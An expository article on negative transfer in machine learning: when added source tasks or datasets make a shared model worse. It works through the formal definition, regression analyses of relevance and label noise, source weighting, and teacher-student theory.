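# Negative transfer: why adding tasks or data sources can make a shared model worse

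## What negative transfer is and how it is measured

Negative transfer occurs when a model trained on extra tasks or datasets does worse on the task of interest than the same kind of model trained without them. Researchers call each extra task or dataset a source, and the task of interest the target. People add sources because they often improve performance on the target.

Several kinds of training involve sources and targets. Transfer learning uses plentiful source data to make up for scarce target data. For example, a hospital with two hundred labelled scans of its own might start by training on a hundred thousand scans from elsewhere. Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once, so that each task acts as a source for the others. In federated learning, each participant's data similarly acts as a source for the others. The data stays with the participants, which may be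 phones, banks or hospitals, and a central server builds a shared model, or a shared set of features, from the updates they send. Each participant can then adapt the result for its own use.

Psychologists were the first to use the term "negative transfer". For example, a driver used to a manual gearbox reaches for a clutch pedal in an automatic car. In memory experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, people learned a list of pairs, then a second list that paired the same first items with new partners, and the second list took them longer to learn. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces transfer learning to educational psychology and dates the first machine-learning study of negative transfer to 2005.

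### Hard parameter sharing

Much of the research concerns networks whose tasks share features. The classic account is Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*. Caruana's networks had one hidden layer, which every task used, and a separate output for each task. Researchers now call this design hard parameter sharing. A shared representation turns the input into features, and a small task-specific part, the head, turns those features into one task's prediction. For $M$ sources, Wang, Mclaughlin and Su (2026), in *On the Power of Source Screening for Learning Shared Feature Extractors*, set out a training problem with one minimisation inside another. The inner one gives each source $i$ the best head for a given set of features, which leaves a loss of

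$$L_i(\phi) = \min_{h}\, F_i(h \circ \phi)$$

The outer one then picks the features with the lowest average loss over all sources:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{L_1(\phi) + L_2(\phi) + \dots + L_M(\phi)}{M}$$

Here $\phi$ is the shared representation, $h \circ \phi$ is a head $h$ applied to the shared features, and $F_i$ is the prediction loss on the data of source $i$. With separate heads, the model can produce different outputs for two tasks on the same input, but it must compute both from the same features. Every source also has the same weight, $1/M$, whether or not the features useful for that source help with the target.

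In Caruana's experiments, training one network on several tasks mostly helped. One network learned to steer on simulated road images while also learning eight extra tasks, such as locating the edges of the road. Its steering error was 0.058, compared with 0.069 for the best of four single-task networks of different sizes. The advantage disappeared when Caruana shuffled the extra labels among the training images, so it had come from the information in those labels.

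Caruana also reported mixed results from a network that ranked pneumonia patients by their risk of death. The network was given a second output that learned the same outcome under a different error measure. The error rate fell by 10.8 per cent among the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, but rose by 1.9 per cent across the lowest-risk half, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Caruana advised testing multi-task learning separately on each problem.

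### The 2005 experiment

In the workshop paper *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) deliberately tried to produce negative transfer. The task was to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. Twenty-one people, eight from a military exercise and thirteen from an academic setting, supplied 3,966 labelled examples. Each example had fifteen features describing the inviter, the proposed meeting and any conflicting appointments. One person served as the target, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples for training and another 100 held back for testing. The source data were all the examples from one or more other people.

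The model was a variant of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as independent evidence for or against a class. The ordinary version, which the paper calls flat, pools everybody's data as if it came from one person. The hierarchical version keeps separate parameters for source and target but assumes that each matching pair comes from a common distribution with an unknown mean and a small variance. The estimated variance shrinks when the data indicate that two people behave alike, which makes their parameters more similar, and grows when the data indicate a difference, which lets the parameters differ more. The third method in the comparison learned only from the target person's examples.

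Source data helped when the two people were similar and hurt when they were dissimilar. The hierarchical model almost always did at least as well as flat pooling, so the adjustable link was useful. But for many pairs of dissimilar people, it did worse than the model trained without the source data. Both the gains and the losses shrank as the number of target examples grew. Two or four examples give very little evidence that two people differ, and by the time there are enough examples to show it, the source data is hardly needed.

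### The formal definition

These comparisons were sensible, but other studies compared different things, and Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, proposed a definition to settle what should count. Let $A$ be a learning method, $S$ the source data, $T$ the target data, and $R$ the expected loss on new target examples. Negative transfer occurs when

$$R(A(S,T)) > R(A(\varnothing,T))$$

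Both sides use the same method, one with the source and the other with an empty set in its place. The negative transfer gap is the left side minus the right side, and a positive gap means harm.

Wang and colleagues stress that negative transfer depends on the algorithm as well as the data. They trained several methods to read handwritten digits, using photographed house numbers as source data, much of which they had corrupted. Adding the house numbers lowered accuracy from 76.0 to 68.3 per cent for a domain-adversarial network, which learns features that make the two kinds of image hard to tell apart. The same data raised accuracy from 74.1 to 78.5 per cent for a deep adaptation network, which reduces a statistical distance between the two sets of features.

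The second point is divergence, the difference between source and target in how inputs and labels occur together. Wang and colleagues call it the root of the problem. In their extreme example, the source has the same inputs as the target but labels drawn uniformly at random, so there is nothing useful to learn from it. To vary divergence gradually, they distorted some of the source images and, independently, gave some of them random labels. With product photographs from Amazon as the source, camera photographs of the same 31 kinds of object as the target, and a tenth of the target labels available, the adversarial network's gap rose from −28.4 percentage points with no corruption to +18.4 at a corruption rate of 90 per cent. Corrupting the labels seems to have mattered more than distorting the images. On an easier pair of datasets, the network still gained 6.5 points from a source with every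 image distorted but every label intact.

Their third point is about the amount of labelled target data. The following figures are for the Amazon source at a 70 per cent corruption rate.

| Share of target training data with labels | Accuracy with the source | Accuracy without it | Negative transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3 | 4.1 | −17.2 |
| 10% | 49.6 | 50.8 | +1.2 |
| 30% | 70.2 | 79.1 | +8.9 |
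| 50% | 70.6 | 89.4 | +18.8 |

Both versions improve with more labels, but the version without the source improves faster, so the source helps at the top of the table, where labels are few, and hurts at the bottom. This looks like the reverse of the 2005 result, where the harm faded as target data grew. The methods probably explain the difference. Hierarchical naive Bayes can rely less on the source as target data grows. The adversarial network's training objective adds the average loss on source examples to the average loss on target examples, so the source keeps its full weight however many target labels there are.

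### A learner free to ignore its source

It may seem odd to tie the definition to a particular method. One could instead call a source harmful if even the best method does worse with it. Wang and colleagues show in a few lines that no source would ever qualify. Take the best method that uses target data alone, and call it $A^*$. Now build a method $A'$ that accepts the source, throws it away and runs $A^*$. Then

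$$\min_A R(A(S,T)) \le R(A'(S,T)) = R(A^*(\varnothing,T)) = \min_A R(A(\varnothing,T))$$

The best method with access to a source is at least as good as the best method without it, because a method can always ignore the source. Negative transfer therefore occurs only when the learner cannot detect that the source is harmful or cannot adjust for it.

Hierarchical naive Bayes with two target examples is in the first position because it can discount the source but has too little evidence to do so well. The adversarial network is in the second position. When Wang and colleagues added a gate that weights each source example by its estimated likelihood under the target distribution relative to the source distribution, the gap in the last row of the table went from +18.8 to −0.8.

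This argument relies on choosing the method with the lowest true risk, which nobody can observe. A practitioner can train with and without the source and keep the model that does better on held-out target data, but this requires labelled target examples, and those who most want a source usually have few.

### The single-task baseline

The measured gap depends on the run without the source. In multi-task research, that run is the single-task baseline, the same kind of network trained only on the target task. A poorly tuned baseline can hide negative transfer, because the multi-task model beats it even though the extra tasks do damage. Poor tuning of the multi-task model produces harm that better settings would remove.

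In Caruana's road experiment, one of the nine tasks was to estimate the brightness of the ground beside the road. The multi-task network had an error of 0.038 on this task, while single-task networks with 2, 4, 8 and 16 hidden units had errors of 0.037, 0.038, 0.039 and 0.038. The extra tasks hurt, helped or made no difference, depending on which single-task network is the baseline, though none of these differences is statistically significant. Caruana usually optimised the size of the single-task network but not the multi-task one, which makes a reported gain more credible and a reported loss less credible.

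Even when single-task and multi-task models share an architecture, the result can depend on the network's size. *You Only Train Once* (2025), on choosing small sets of measurements from large molecular datasets, compared single-task and multi-task training in identical networks with two hidden layers, and multi-task training did worse. With a third hidden layer, multi-task training matched or beat the two-layer single-task result. The first comparison meets the definition of negative transfer for a network of that size, but it doesn't show that the tasks are incompatible. A fair second comparison would have given the single-task network a third layer too.

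Training settings matter at least as much. *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017) tried 196 random configurations for each set-up in tasks that label the words of a sentence. Multi-task results varied more than single-task ones. Some multi-task configurations did badly, while others clearly beat every single-task result. A researcher who tries five configurations could therefore conclude either that multi-task training helps or that it hurts.

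Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, measured how much the choice of learning rates can change a result. They simulated the common practice of trying only three learning rates, each ten times the last, and shifted the starting point of the grid. The best result varied 6 to 7 times as much as it did when they repeated a single setting with different random seeds, so error bars from repeated runs can badly understate the uncertainty. Their study compares ways of training multi-task models and has no single-task baselines, but a comparison with a single-task model is open to the same error. Such errors may explain why published results conflict. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, cite some studies in which plain multi-task training beats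 separate models and others in which it does worse. In reinforcement learning, they take the conflict as a sign of confounding factors in the evaluations.

The obvious remedy is to tune the multi-task and single-task models with equal care. *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022) searches over the main settings for every model and reports the average percentage change from the single-task baselines. This average can hide negative transfer, because a 6 per cent gain on one task and a 4 per cent loss on another average to a 1 per cent improvement. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), on a Chinese fusion experiment, uses a stricter rule and records negative transfer if any task falls below its own baseline. All ten of the best ordinary multi-task models showed negative transfer by this rule, with the same task falling below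 its baseline each time, while another consistently beat its own.

### Relevance and data quality

When a data source makes a model worse, people usually suspect low relevance or poor quality, which are easy to confuse. Suppose someone wants to know how long it will take to cycle to a new job. A neighbour who drives the route has exact times for every trip. These data are high quality but have low relevance, because they measure driving time. A colleague who cycles the route remembers the times only vaguely, sometimes ten minutes too high and sometimes ten too low. Those estimates are relevant, but the errors make them low quality.

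If the cyclist's errors go both ways, the average of fifty recollections will be close to the truth, but fifty more car journeys will only give a more precise estimate that is still wrong.

A source's relevance is how closely its correct answers, or the features needed to predict them, match those of the target. Its quality is how informative its examples are about its own correct answers. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) compares data of different quality on the same subject matter. Adding data from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, improved the results, while adding noisy FashionMNIST data made them worse.

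Zhang and colleagues likewise list divergence between source and target separately from the quality of the source data, though Wang, Mclaughlin and Su doubt that relevance and quality explain every case. The 2018 definition of divergence does not distinguish poor data from irrelevant data, because a source with random labels and a clean source labeled for another task both differ from the target in how inputs and labels occur together. The corruption experiments therefore show that a bad enough source does harm, but not whether a practitioner should clean the source or look for a different one.

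## Pooling two linear regressions with different answers

With linear regression, researchers can vary a source's relevance while keeping its quality fixed, and calculate the effect on the target. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for one source and one target in *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*.

Suppose a letting agency wants to predict rents in one town and has rental records from that town and another. The two sets of records are equally accurate, but a second bathroom adds more to the rent in one town than in the other. A model that fits one set of prices to all the records has more data, but some of it reflects the other town's prices.

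### The pooled estimate

In both tasks, the label is a weighted sum of $p$ inputs plus a random error:

$$y = x^\top \beta_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $i$ is 1 for the source and 2 for the target. The source and target labels are equally noisy, with error variance $\sigma^2$. Each coefficient vector $\beta_i$ is the sum of a part common to both tasks and an independent random part whose $p$ entries have mean zero and variance $\mu^2/p$. The expected squared distance between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ is then $2\mu^2$, so a larger $\mu$ means a less relevant source. Yang and colleagues call a difference in coefficients model shift and a difference in input distribution covariate shift.

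The model is hard parameter sharing in its simplest form. The shared representation is a single direction, a list of $p$ weights that turns each input into one number, and each task's head multiplies that number by a constant. If the common part of the coefficients is large compared with the differences, the two constants come out almost equal. The model then amounts to ordinary least squares on the pooled data. With $X_i$ for the inputs of task $i$, $Y_i$ for its labels and $S_i = X_i^\top X_i$, the estimate is

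$$\hat\beta = (S_1+S_2)^{-1}(X_1^\top Y_1 + X_2^\top Y_2)$$

Replacing each label by its formula gives the error of this estimate on the target:

$$\hat\beta - \beta_2 = (S_1+S_2)^{-1}S_1(\beta_1-\beta_2) + (S_1+S_2)^{-1}(X_1^\top\varepsilon_1 + X_2^\top\varepsilon_2)$$

The term with $\beta_1-\beta_2$ is the bias. It pulls the estimate towards the source's coefficients and is zero without a source. The term with $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ comes from random errors in the labels and produces the variance, which shrinks with more data. Adding the source therefore always increases the bias and reduces the variance.

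Let $N$ be the total number of examples, $n_1$ from the source and $n_2$ from the target, and let $q = n_1/N$ be the source's share. For independent inputs of unit variance, the excess risk of the pooled estimate is close to

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{N-p} + 2\mu^2\left[q^2 + q(1-q)\,\frac{p}{N-p}\right]$$

when $p$ and the sample sizes are large. The fraction before the plus sign is the variance. In the brackets, the main part of the bias is the square of the source's share of the data, and the remainder is a correction for limited samples. Least squares on the target alone has no bias and an excess risk of

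$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n_2-p}$$

This comparison fits the definition of negative transfer exactly, because the method is least squares in both cases, with the source and without it.

### Three regimes

With unlimited source data, the variance disappears and the pooled estimate settles on the source's coefficients. The excess risk is then $2\mu^2$. If this is no larger than the excess risk without the source, pooling helps however much source data there is. The condition is

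$$\mu^2 \le \frac{\sigma^2 p}{2(n_2-p)}$$

A higher threshold comes from the effect of the first few source examples. Each of them adds about $2\mu^2 p/(n_2(n_2-p))$ to the bias and takes about $\sigma^2 p/(n_2-p)^2$ off the variance. When the increase in bias is at least as large as the reduction in variance, pooling hurts from the start, and Yang and colleagues prove that no larger amount of source data makes up for it. This happens when

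$$\mu^2 \ge \frac{\sigma^2 n_2}{2(n_2-p)}$$

Between the two thresholds, the source helps up to a certain number of examples and hurts beyond it.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with 100 inputs, 300 target examples and $\sigma = 1/2$. The excess risk without the source is $0.25 \times 100/200 = 0.125$, and the thresholds are $\mu = 0.25$ and $\mu \approx 0.43$. The formula gives the following excess risks with the source.

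| $\mu$ | 100 source examples | 300 | 1,000 | Unlimited | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.093 | 0.074 | 0.069 | 0.080 | Always helps |
| 0.3 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.180 | Helps up to about 836 examples |
| 0.35 | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.169 | 0.245 | Helps up to about 319 examples |
| 0.45 | 0.134 | 0.172 | 0.266 | 0.405 | Always hurts |

Yang and colleagues simulated these four values of $\mu$ with up to 1,000 source examples, and the results closely followed the formula. (Their introduction groups $\mu = 0.2$ with the mixed cases, but by their own theorem it is always helpful.)

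The best amount of source data is well below the break-even point. At $\mu = 0.3$, the excess risk is lowest, at about 0.102, with roughly 200 source examples. Even at $\mu = 0.2$, it reaches its minimum near 700 examples and then rises towards 0.080. Going from 700 source examples to 5,000 there would make the model worse, though still better than one trained without source data.

More target data lowers both thresholds. With 1,000 target examples instead of 300, they would be about 0.12 and 0.37, and a large enough source at $\mu = 0.2$ would do harm. The negative transfer gap in Wang and colleagues' adversarial network similarly grew with the number of target labels. Noisier labels in both tasks raise the thresholds, because there is more variance for the source to remove.

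These results assume normally distributed inputs and more target examples than input variables, since otherwise least squares on the target has no unique solution. The exact thresholds also require at least three target examples per input variable. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* studies models with more parameters than examples and also finds conditions under which using a source improves on using the target data alone.

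### When only the inputs differ

Now suppose that every feature of a flat adds the same amount to the rent in both towns, but one town has more large flats and the other has more new ones. The coefficients are equal, so pooling adds no bias and still reduces the variance. The source data always helps, and the distribution of its inputs affects only how much it helps.

Yang and colleagues consider sources whose inputs vary more widely than the target's in some directions and less widely in others, with each increase matched by a decrease by the same factor. Such a source helps more than a source with the target's input distribution if both have fewer samples than the target, and less if both have more.

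A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 300 target examples and 100 source examples, and the source inputs have twice the target's spread in half of the directions and half the target's spread in the rest. The information an example carries about a coefficient grows with the square of the spread, so each source example counts as four target examples in the wide directions and a quarter of one in the narrow directions. The effective totals are then 700 and 325, compared with 400 in every direction if the source matched the target. The variance in each direction is proportional to one over the total, so the average variance across all directions is about 10 per cent lower with the mismatched source.

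With 900 source examples, the totals are 3,900 in the wide directions and 525 in the narrow ones, compared with 1,200 in both from a matching source, and the average variance is about 30 per cent higher than with the matching source. The 300 target examples are now too few to make up for the source's shortage in the narrow directions, and the wide directions already have more data than necessary.

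Covariate shift can therefore make a source less useful, but in this setting negative transfer can occur only if the coefficients differ.

### A test on text

In *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, an earlier version of the same paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for these effects in neural networks with hard parameter sharing. They used six text-classification datasets, with tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, recognising subjective sentences and sorting questions by type. With 1,000 target examples, accuracy on the target rose and then fell as the number of source examples grew from 100 to 3,000. The linear model shows the same pattern between its two thresholds.

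This suggested adding source data in batches and stopping when accuracy on held-out target data drops. Across the 15 possible pairs of datasets, the procedure matched the accuracy of ordinary training with about a third of the computation. However, it also stopped once it reached the accuracy of a network trained on the target alone, so the experiment shows that the procedure reduces computation, but not that it finds the best amount of source data.

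### The width of the shared layer

In the linear model, the two tasks affect each other only because they have to share one direction. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that this effect disappears when the shared layer has at least as many directions as there are tasks. Each linear regression needs only one direction, so a wide enough layer can store every task's own least-squares solution as a separate direction, and each head can use the one for its task. This gives the lowest possible training error on every task, so joint training produces the same predictions as training separate models, and the sources neither help nor hurt.

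The change is gradual when there are many tasks. Yang and colleagues analysed $t$ regressions that share the same $n$ inputs but have different labels, with a shared layer of $k$ directions. For inputs of unit variance, the average excess risk of joint training minus that of separate training is close to

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{t}\right)\left(\mu^2 - \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n-p}\right)$$

for any $k$ below $t$. The bracket with $\mu^2$ determines whether joint training helps or hurts, and the width only scales the effect. With ten tasks, a single shared direction gives 90 per cent of the possible gain or loss and five directions give half. As the width approaches ten, the effect goes to zero. When the tasks are close enough for sharing to help, one direction is best, and when they are not, every width below ten does harm.

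The proofs concern models that reach the lowest possible training error, and real networks may stop well short of it. Wu and colleagues therefore tested width on the same six text datasets. They tuned the size of a recurrent network, first separately for each task and then for all six together. The best separate networks had 1,205 output units in total, while the best shared network had 100. Average accuracy rose from 82.6 per cent with separate networks to 85.1 per cent with the shared one. But even the width that was best on average caused negative transfer on two tasks. Accuracy fell from 91.5 to 89.5 per cent on recognising subjective sentences and from 85.7 to 78.7 per cent on sorting questions.

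### Aligning the features

Covariate shift can do more damage when the coefficients also differ a little. Wu and colleagues simulated a source and a target with nearly the same coefficients and no noise in the labels. The source helped when the inputs of both tasks varied mainly in the same directions. When the source's inputs varied mainly in other directions, it hurt with few examples and helped only once it had many more. Such a source, when small, provides little information about the coefficients that matter most for the target.

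Their remedy is to insert a trainable matrix between each task's inputs and the shared layer. The matrix can rotate and stretch the inputs so that the directions in which one task's data varies most line up with those of another. On the text datasets, this raised accuracy for 13 of the 15 pairs, by up to 4.1 percentage points, and by one measure it made the two tasks' features vary more similarly in all 15. On five language-understanding tasks, it raised the average score of BERT-large, a widely used language model, by 2.35 points. In the 2021 experiments of Yang and colleagues, alignment helped more as the source grew to three times the size of the target, which fits their result that a mismatch in the inputs does more harm when the source is large.

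Some of the improvement could come from the tasks sharing less rather than from better alignment. The matrices give each task its own parameters, and in the linear model an unrestricted matrix is enough to reproduce the task's separate solution.

### Why an upper bound cannot show harm

Earlier theory took a different approach to combining source and target data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that minimise a weighted average of the error on the two training sets:

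$$\alpha\,\hat\varepsilon_T(h) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat\varepsilon_S(h)$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\hat\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the error rates of classifier $h$ on the target and source examples, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the target. Training on this average is risky because a classifier may do well on it and badly on the target. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, on new data, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most

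$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}D + \lambda\right)$$

The quantity $D$ measures how much the two input distributions differ in ways that matter to the classifiers under consideration, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any one of those classifiers can achieve. Roughly, $D$ reflects covariate shift, while $\lambda$ is large when the two tasks need different answers.

From this they derive an upper limit on the target error and choose the $\alpha$ that minimizes it. The minimized limit is never higher than the limit for the target data alone, because $\alpha = 1$ is one of the options. In their experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate weights did better than using only the source, using only the target or counting all examples equally.

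But an upper limit on the error cannot show that a source does harm. Suppose the theory guarantees an error below 30 per cent with the source and below 20 per cent without it. The true errors could still be 10 per cent with the source and 15 per cent without it, in which case the source helps. Proving harm requires showing that the error is above some value with the source and below that value without it. The regression formulas make this possible because they give the excess risk itself, apart from a small approximation error.

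The same difficulty affects results about the minimax rate, the best guarantee on worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. Yang and colleagues show that one can come within a constant factor of this rate with a simple rule, which pools the data if the coefficients are close enough and otherwise discards the source. In the running example with 300 source examples, the cut-off in their proof is a squared distance of about 0.33 between the coefficient vectors. Just below it, the rule pools the data and the excess risk is about 0.15, compared with 0.125 without the source. A method can therefore achieve the best possible rate and still produce negative transfer. Setting the cut-off where pooling stops helping would avoid this, but that requires knowing the distance between the coefficients.

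### Giving the source less weight

Negative transfer in the regression example comes from giving source and target examples equal weight. If each source example instead counts as $w$ of a target example, then for small $w$ the squared bias is proportional to $w^2$ and the reduction in variance is proportional to $w$. The squared bias therefore shrinks faster than the reduction in variance as $w$ decreases, so some positive weight always makes the source helpful. This is true even at $\mu = 0.45$, where pooling with equal weights hurts from the first example.

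The right weight is hard to find. In simulations with 50 inputs and 100 examples per task, Yang and colleagues used held-out data to choose the weight and a penalty on large coefficients. Their estimate beat least squares on the target at every level of model shift they tried. But the held-out set was as large as the training set, and ordinary least squares didn't use it because it had no settings to tune. A fairer comparison would have trained least squares on both sets.

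In *Transfer Learning for Ridge Regression with Random Coefficients*, Zhang and Li derive formulas for the best weights in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Their methods consistently beat both pooling and training on the target alone, in simulations and in medical applications, including predicting colorectal cancer from gut bacteria.

A model can also share less by giving each task its own coefficients and penalising the difference between them. Yang and colleagues found that this soft sharing reduced negative transfer in their simulations, particularly when the coefficients were further apart.

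### Changing the source's labels

Tiomoko, Couillet and Tiomoko Ali (2020), in *Large Dimensional Analysis and Improvement of Multi Task Learning*, adjust the source's labels instead of its weight. Their classifier uses least squares to compute a score for each example, then assigns a class according to whether the score is above a threshold. Each task's coefficients are the sum of a shared part and a task-specific part. The training labels are usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other in every task. Tiomoko and colleagues allow any numbers as labels and work out which ones minimise the error rate on the target when the data are large.

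The answer depends on how the classes are positioned relative to each other. Each task has a line running from the average example of one class to the average example of the other. In the simplest version of the model, if the source's line is at right angles to the target's, the source contains no information about how to separate the target classes, and the best label for all source examples is zero. Labeling them +1 and −1 would leave the average score of each target class unchanged but make individual scores vary more, so more would fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

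Source examples labeled zero stay in the training set but no longer push the two classes apart. In practice, the learner has to estimate the angle from the data, so the labels come out close to zero and the learner almost discards the source. If the two lines point in opposite directions, the usual source labels make the model worse on the target, and flipping their signs makes the source useful.

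In theory, joint training with the best labels is at least as good as separate training. Tiomoko and colleagues tested the method on four image collections that share ten categories, using each collection as a source for each of the others. Average accuracy over the twelve pairs was 94.7 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for the same kind of classifier with the usual labels. The largest improvement was from 78.7 to 93.8 per cent, while accuracy fell by less than one point on two pairs. The comparison did not include a classifier trained on the target alone, so it shows that choosing the labels well improves transfer, but not that it removed negative transfer from every pair.

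## A source with noisy labels

A source can have the same correct answers as the target and still do harm if its labels are noisy. Suppose someone weighs a parcel ten times on a good scale and ten times on a cheap one. Neither scale reads systematically high or low, but the cheap scale's errors are typically three times as large. Its readings are just as relevant, because they measure the same weight, and differ only in quality.

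### Averaging good and bad measurements

Let the target be $n$ measurements with variance 1, and the source $m$ measurements of the same quantity with variance $s^2$. The plain average of all the measurements has variance

$$\frac{n + m s^2}{(n+m)^2}$$

The average of the target measurements alone has variance $1/n$. Comparing the two shows that pooling hurts exactly when

$$s^2 > 2 + \frac{m}{n}$$

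For the parcel, $n = m = 10$ and $s^2 = 9$, well above the threshold of 3. Pooling raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.25, so discarding the cheap scale's readings would be better.

It would be better still to keep them and give each one a weight of $1/s^2$, or one ninth. This is inverse-variance weighting, and it gives the lowest variance of any weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{n + m/s^2}$$

The variance is now 0.09, slightly lower than without the cheap scale. Both averages use the same twenty readings, so the plain average's higher variance comes from weighting them equally.

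The amount of source data also matters, as these variances for ten good readings show.

| Cheap readings | 0 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.041 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.031 |

With equal weights, a few noisy readings hurt the model and a few hundred help it. Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their regressions, where a moderately irrelevant source helped in small amounts and hurt in large ones. More data averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a difference between the source's correct answers and the target's.

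Noise is also easier to measure than irrelevance. The spread of the cheap scale's readings gives an estimate of $s^2$ without any target data, and the estimate can be rough. With ten readings from each scale, any weight below one quarter beats discarding the source, so any estimate of $s^2$ above 4 works. If the errors follow a normal distribution, ten readings give an estimate above 4 about nine times in ten. But the spread can't be used to detect a constant error, such as a scale that always reads 200 grams too high.

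### Noise and relevance in one formula

In regression, a source can be both noisy and different from the target. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, analyse tasks that share the same inputs but have different labels, as when two surveyors value the same flats. Their method fits one set of coefficients to all the labels, with weight 1 on the target and an adjustable weight on each source. For one source with weight $w$, the excess risk is

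$$\frac{v\,(\sigma_T^2 + w^2\sigma_S^2) + w^2 D}{(1+w)^2}, \qquad v = \frac{d}{n-d-1}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the noise variances of the target and source labels, $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of inputs. $D$ is the average squared difference between the two tasks' correct answers. Without the source, the excess risk is $v\sigma_T^2$.

If the correct answers are the same, $D$ is zero and equal weighting hurts when the source's noise variance is more than three times the target's. This is the parcel threshold for equal numbers of measurements. If the answers differ, equal weighting helps only when

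$$D < v\,(3\sigma_T^2 - \sigma_S^2)$$

A cleaner source can therefore differ more from the target before it does harm. The best weight depends on both faults:

$$w = \frac{v\,\sigma_T^2}{v\,\sigma_S^2 + D}$$

When $D = 0$, this is inverse-variance weighting. When $D$ is above zero, the best weight shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, because $v$ shrinks and $D$ doesn't. The learner has to estimate the noise and the coefficients from the data. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting weights approach the best ones as the sample grows, provided the best weights are unique and the weights stay bounded. In a simulation where the source was cleaner than the target but moderately different from it, using the source helped only when its weight was small, and large weights made the results worse.

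For any fixed weight in this formula, more noise in the source increases the error on the target, however relevant the source is. Source noise also reduces the benefit of transfer in other linear theories, so all of these theories imply that cleaning a source's labels can only help. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) finds that the gain from transfer shrinks steadily as source noise grows, and *When to Transfer* (2025) finds that gains are largest when the target is noisy and the source is clean and closely aligned with it.

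### Teachers and students

Neural networks with separate heads can behave differently. Researchers often study them with a teacher-student design, in which a teacher network generates the correct answers and a student network learns from noisy versions of them. This lets the researchers set each task's noise and relatedness exactly and test the student against the true answers.

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, use linear teachers and students. A linear teacher multiplies the input by a matrix, which the singular value decomposition splits into separate patterns:

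$$W = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each pattern takes the input's component along a direction $v$, multiplies it by a strength $s$ and outputs the result along a direction $u$. The directions are called singular vectors and the strengths singular values. Lampinen and Ganguli keep the noise constant, so the strength of a pattern is also its signal-to-noise ratio.

Patterns that are too weak can't be recovered from the noisy training data. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the threshold is a strength of about 0.84. Among patterns above the threshold, the student learns the strongest first. It starts to fit the noise later, so stopping training early helps.

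For two tasks with one pattern each, relatedness is the alignment $q$ between their input directions. It is 1 if both tasks need the same feature of the input and 0 if they need features at right angles. The output directions don't affect relatedness, so two tasks can require quite different responses and still help each other, as long as the responses depend on the same features.

Lampinen and Ganguli define the transfer benefit as the test error on task A after separate training minus the error after joint training with task B, each at its best stopping point. This is the negative transfer gap with its sign reversed, so a negative benefit means harm. They found three patterns:

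- A task at the threshold, which the student could not learn alone, became learnable with help from a strong, aligned task.
- A task with strength 3 gained from well-aligned tasks and lost from poorly aligned ones, and both effects grew with the other task's strength.
- A task with strength 100 changed very little, and any change was for the worse unless the tasks were very well aligned.

The losses arise partly because joint training rearranges the patterns. Two tasks of equal strength $s$ and alignment $q$ combine into one pattern for what they have in common, with strength $s\sqrt{1+q}$, and one for how they differ, with strength $s\sqrt{1-q}$. If both tasks have strength 3 and the alignment is 0.6, these strengths are about 3.8 and 1.9. The common part becomes easier to learn, but the strength of the difference falls closer to the noise level, and task A needs both. Noise from task B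 can also leak into the student's answers for task A.

Nonlinear networks gave qualitatively similar results. In these experiments, a stronger task has larger outputs as well as cleaner labels. The larger outputs give it more influence on a squared-error loss, which may cause some of the interference.

### Clean, unrelated tasks do the damage

*Generalization in multitask deep neural classifiers* (Lee and Ndirango, 2019) extends the theory to classification, which largely avoids this problem. The paper's teacher computes a score for each class and outputs only the highest-scoring class. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the labels, so a stronger signal with the same noise is equivalent to the same signal with less noise.

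The student has a shared layer and a head for each of two tasks, which have equal weight in the loss. Lee and Ndirango define relatedness as the alignment of the teachers' input singular vectors. They define the multitask benefit as the lowest test loss from training on the main task alone minus the lowest from joint training. Their main experiments used ten classes, signal strengths from 0.01 to 100 and relatedness from 0 to 1.

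Related tasks helped more when their labels were cleaner. Unrelated tasks hurt performance on the main task when their labels were clean, but had little effect when their labels were noisy. Cleaning the labels of an unrelated source could therefore make it harmful.

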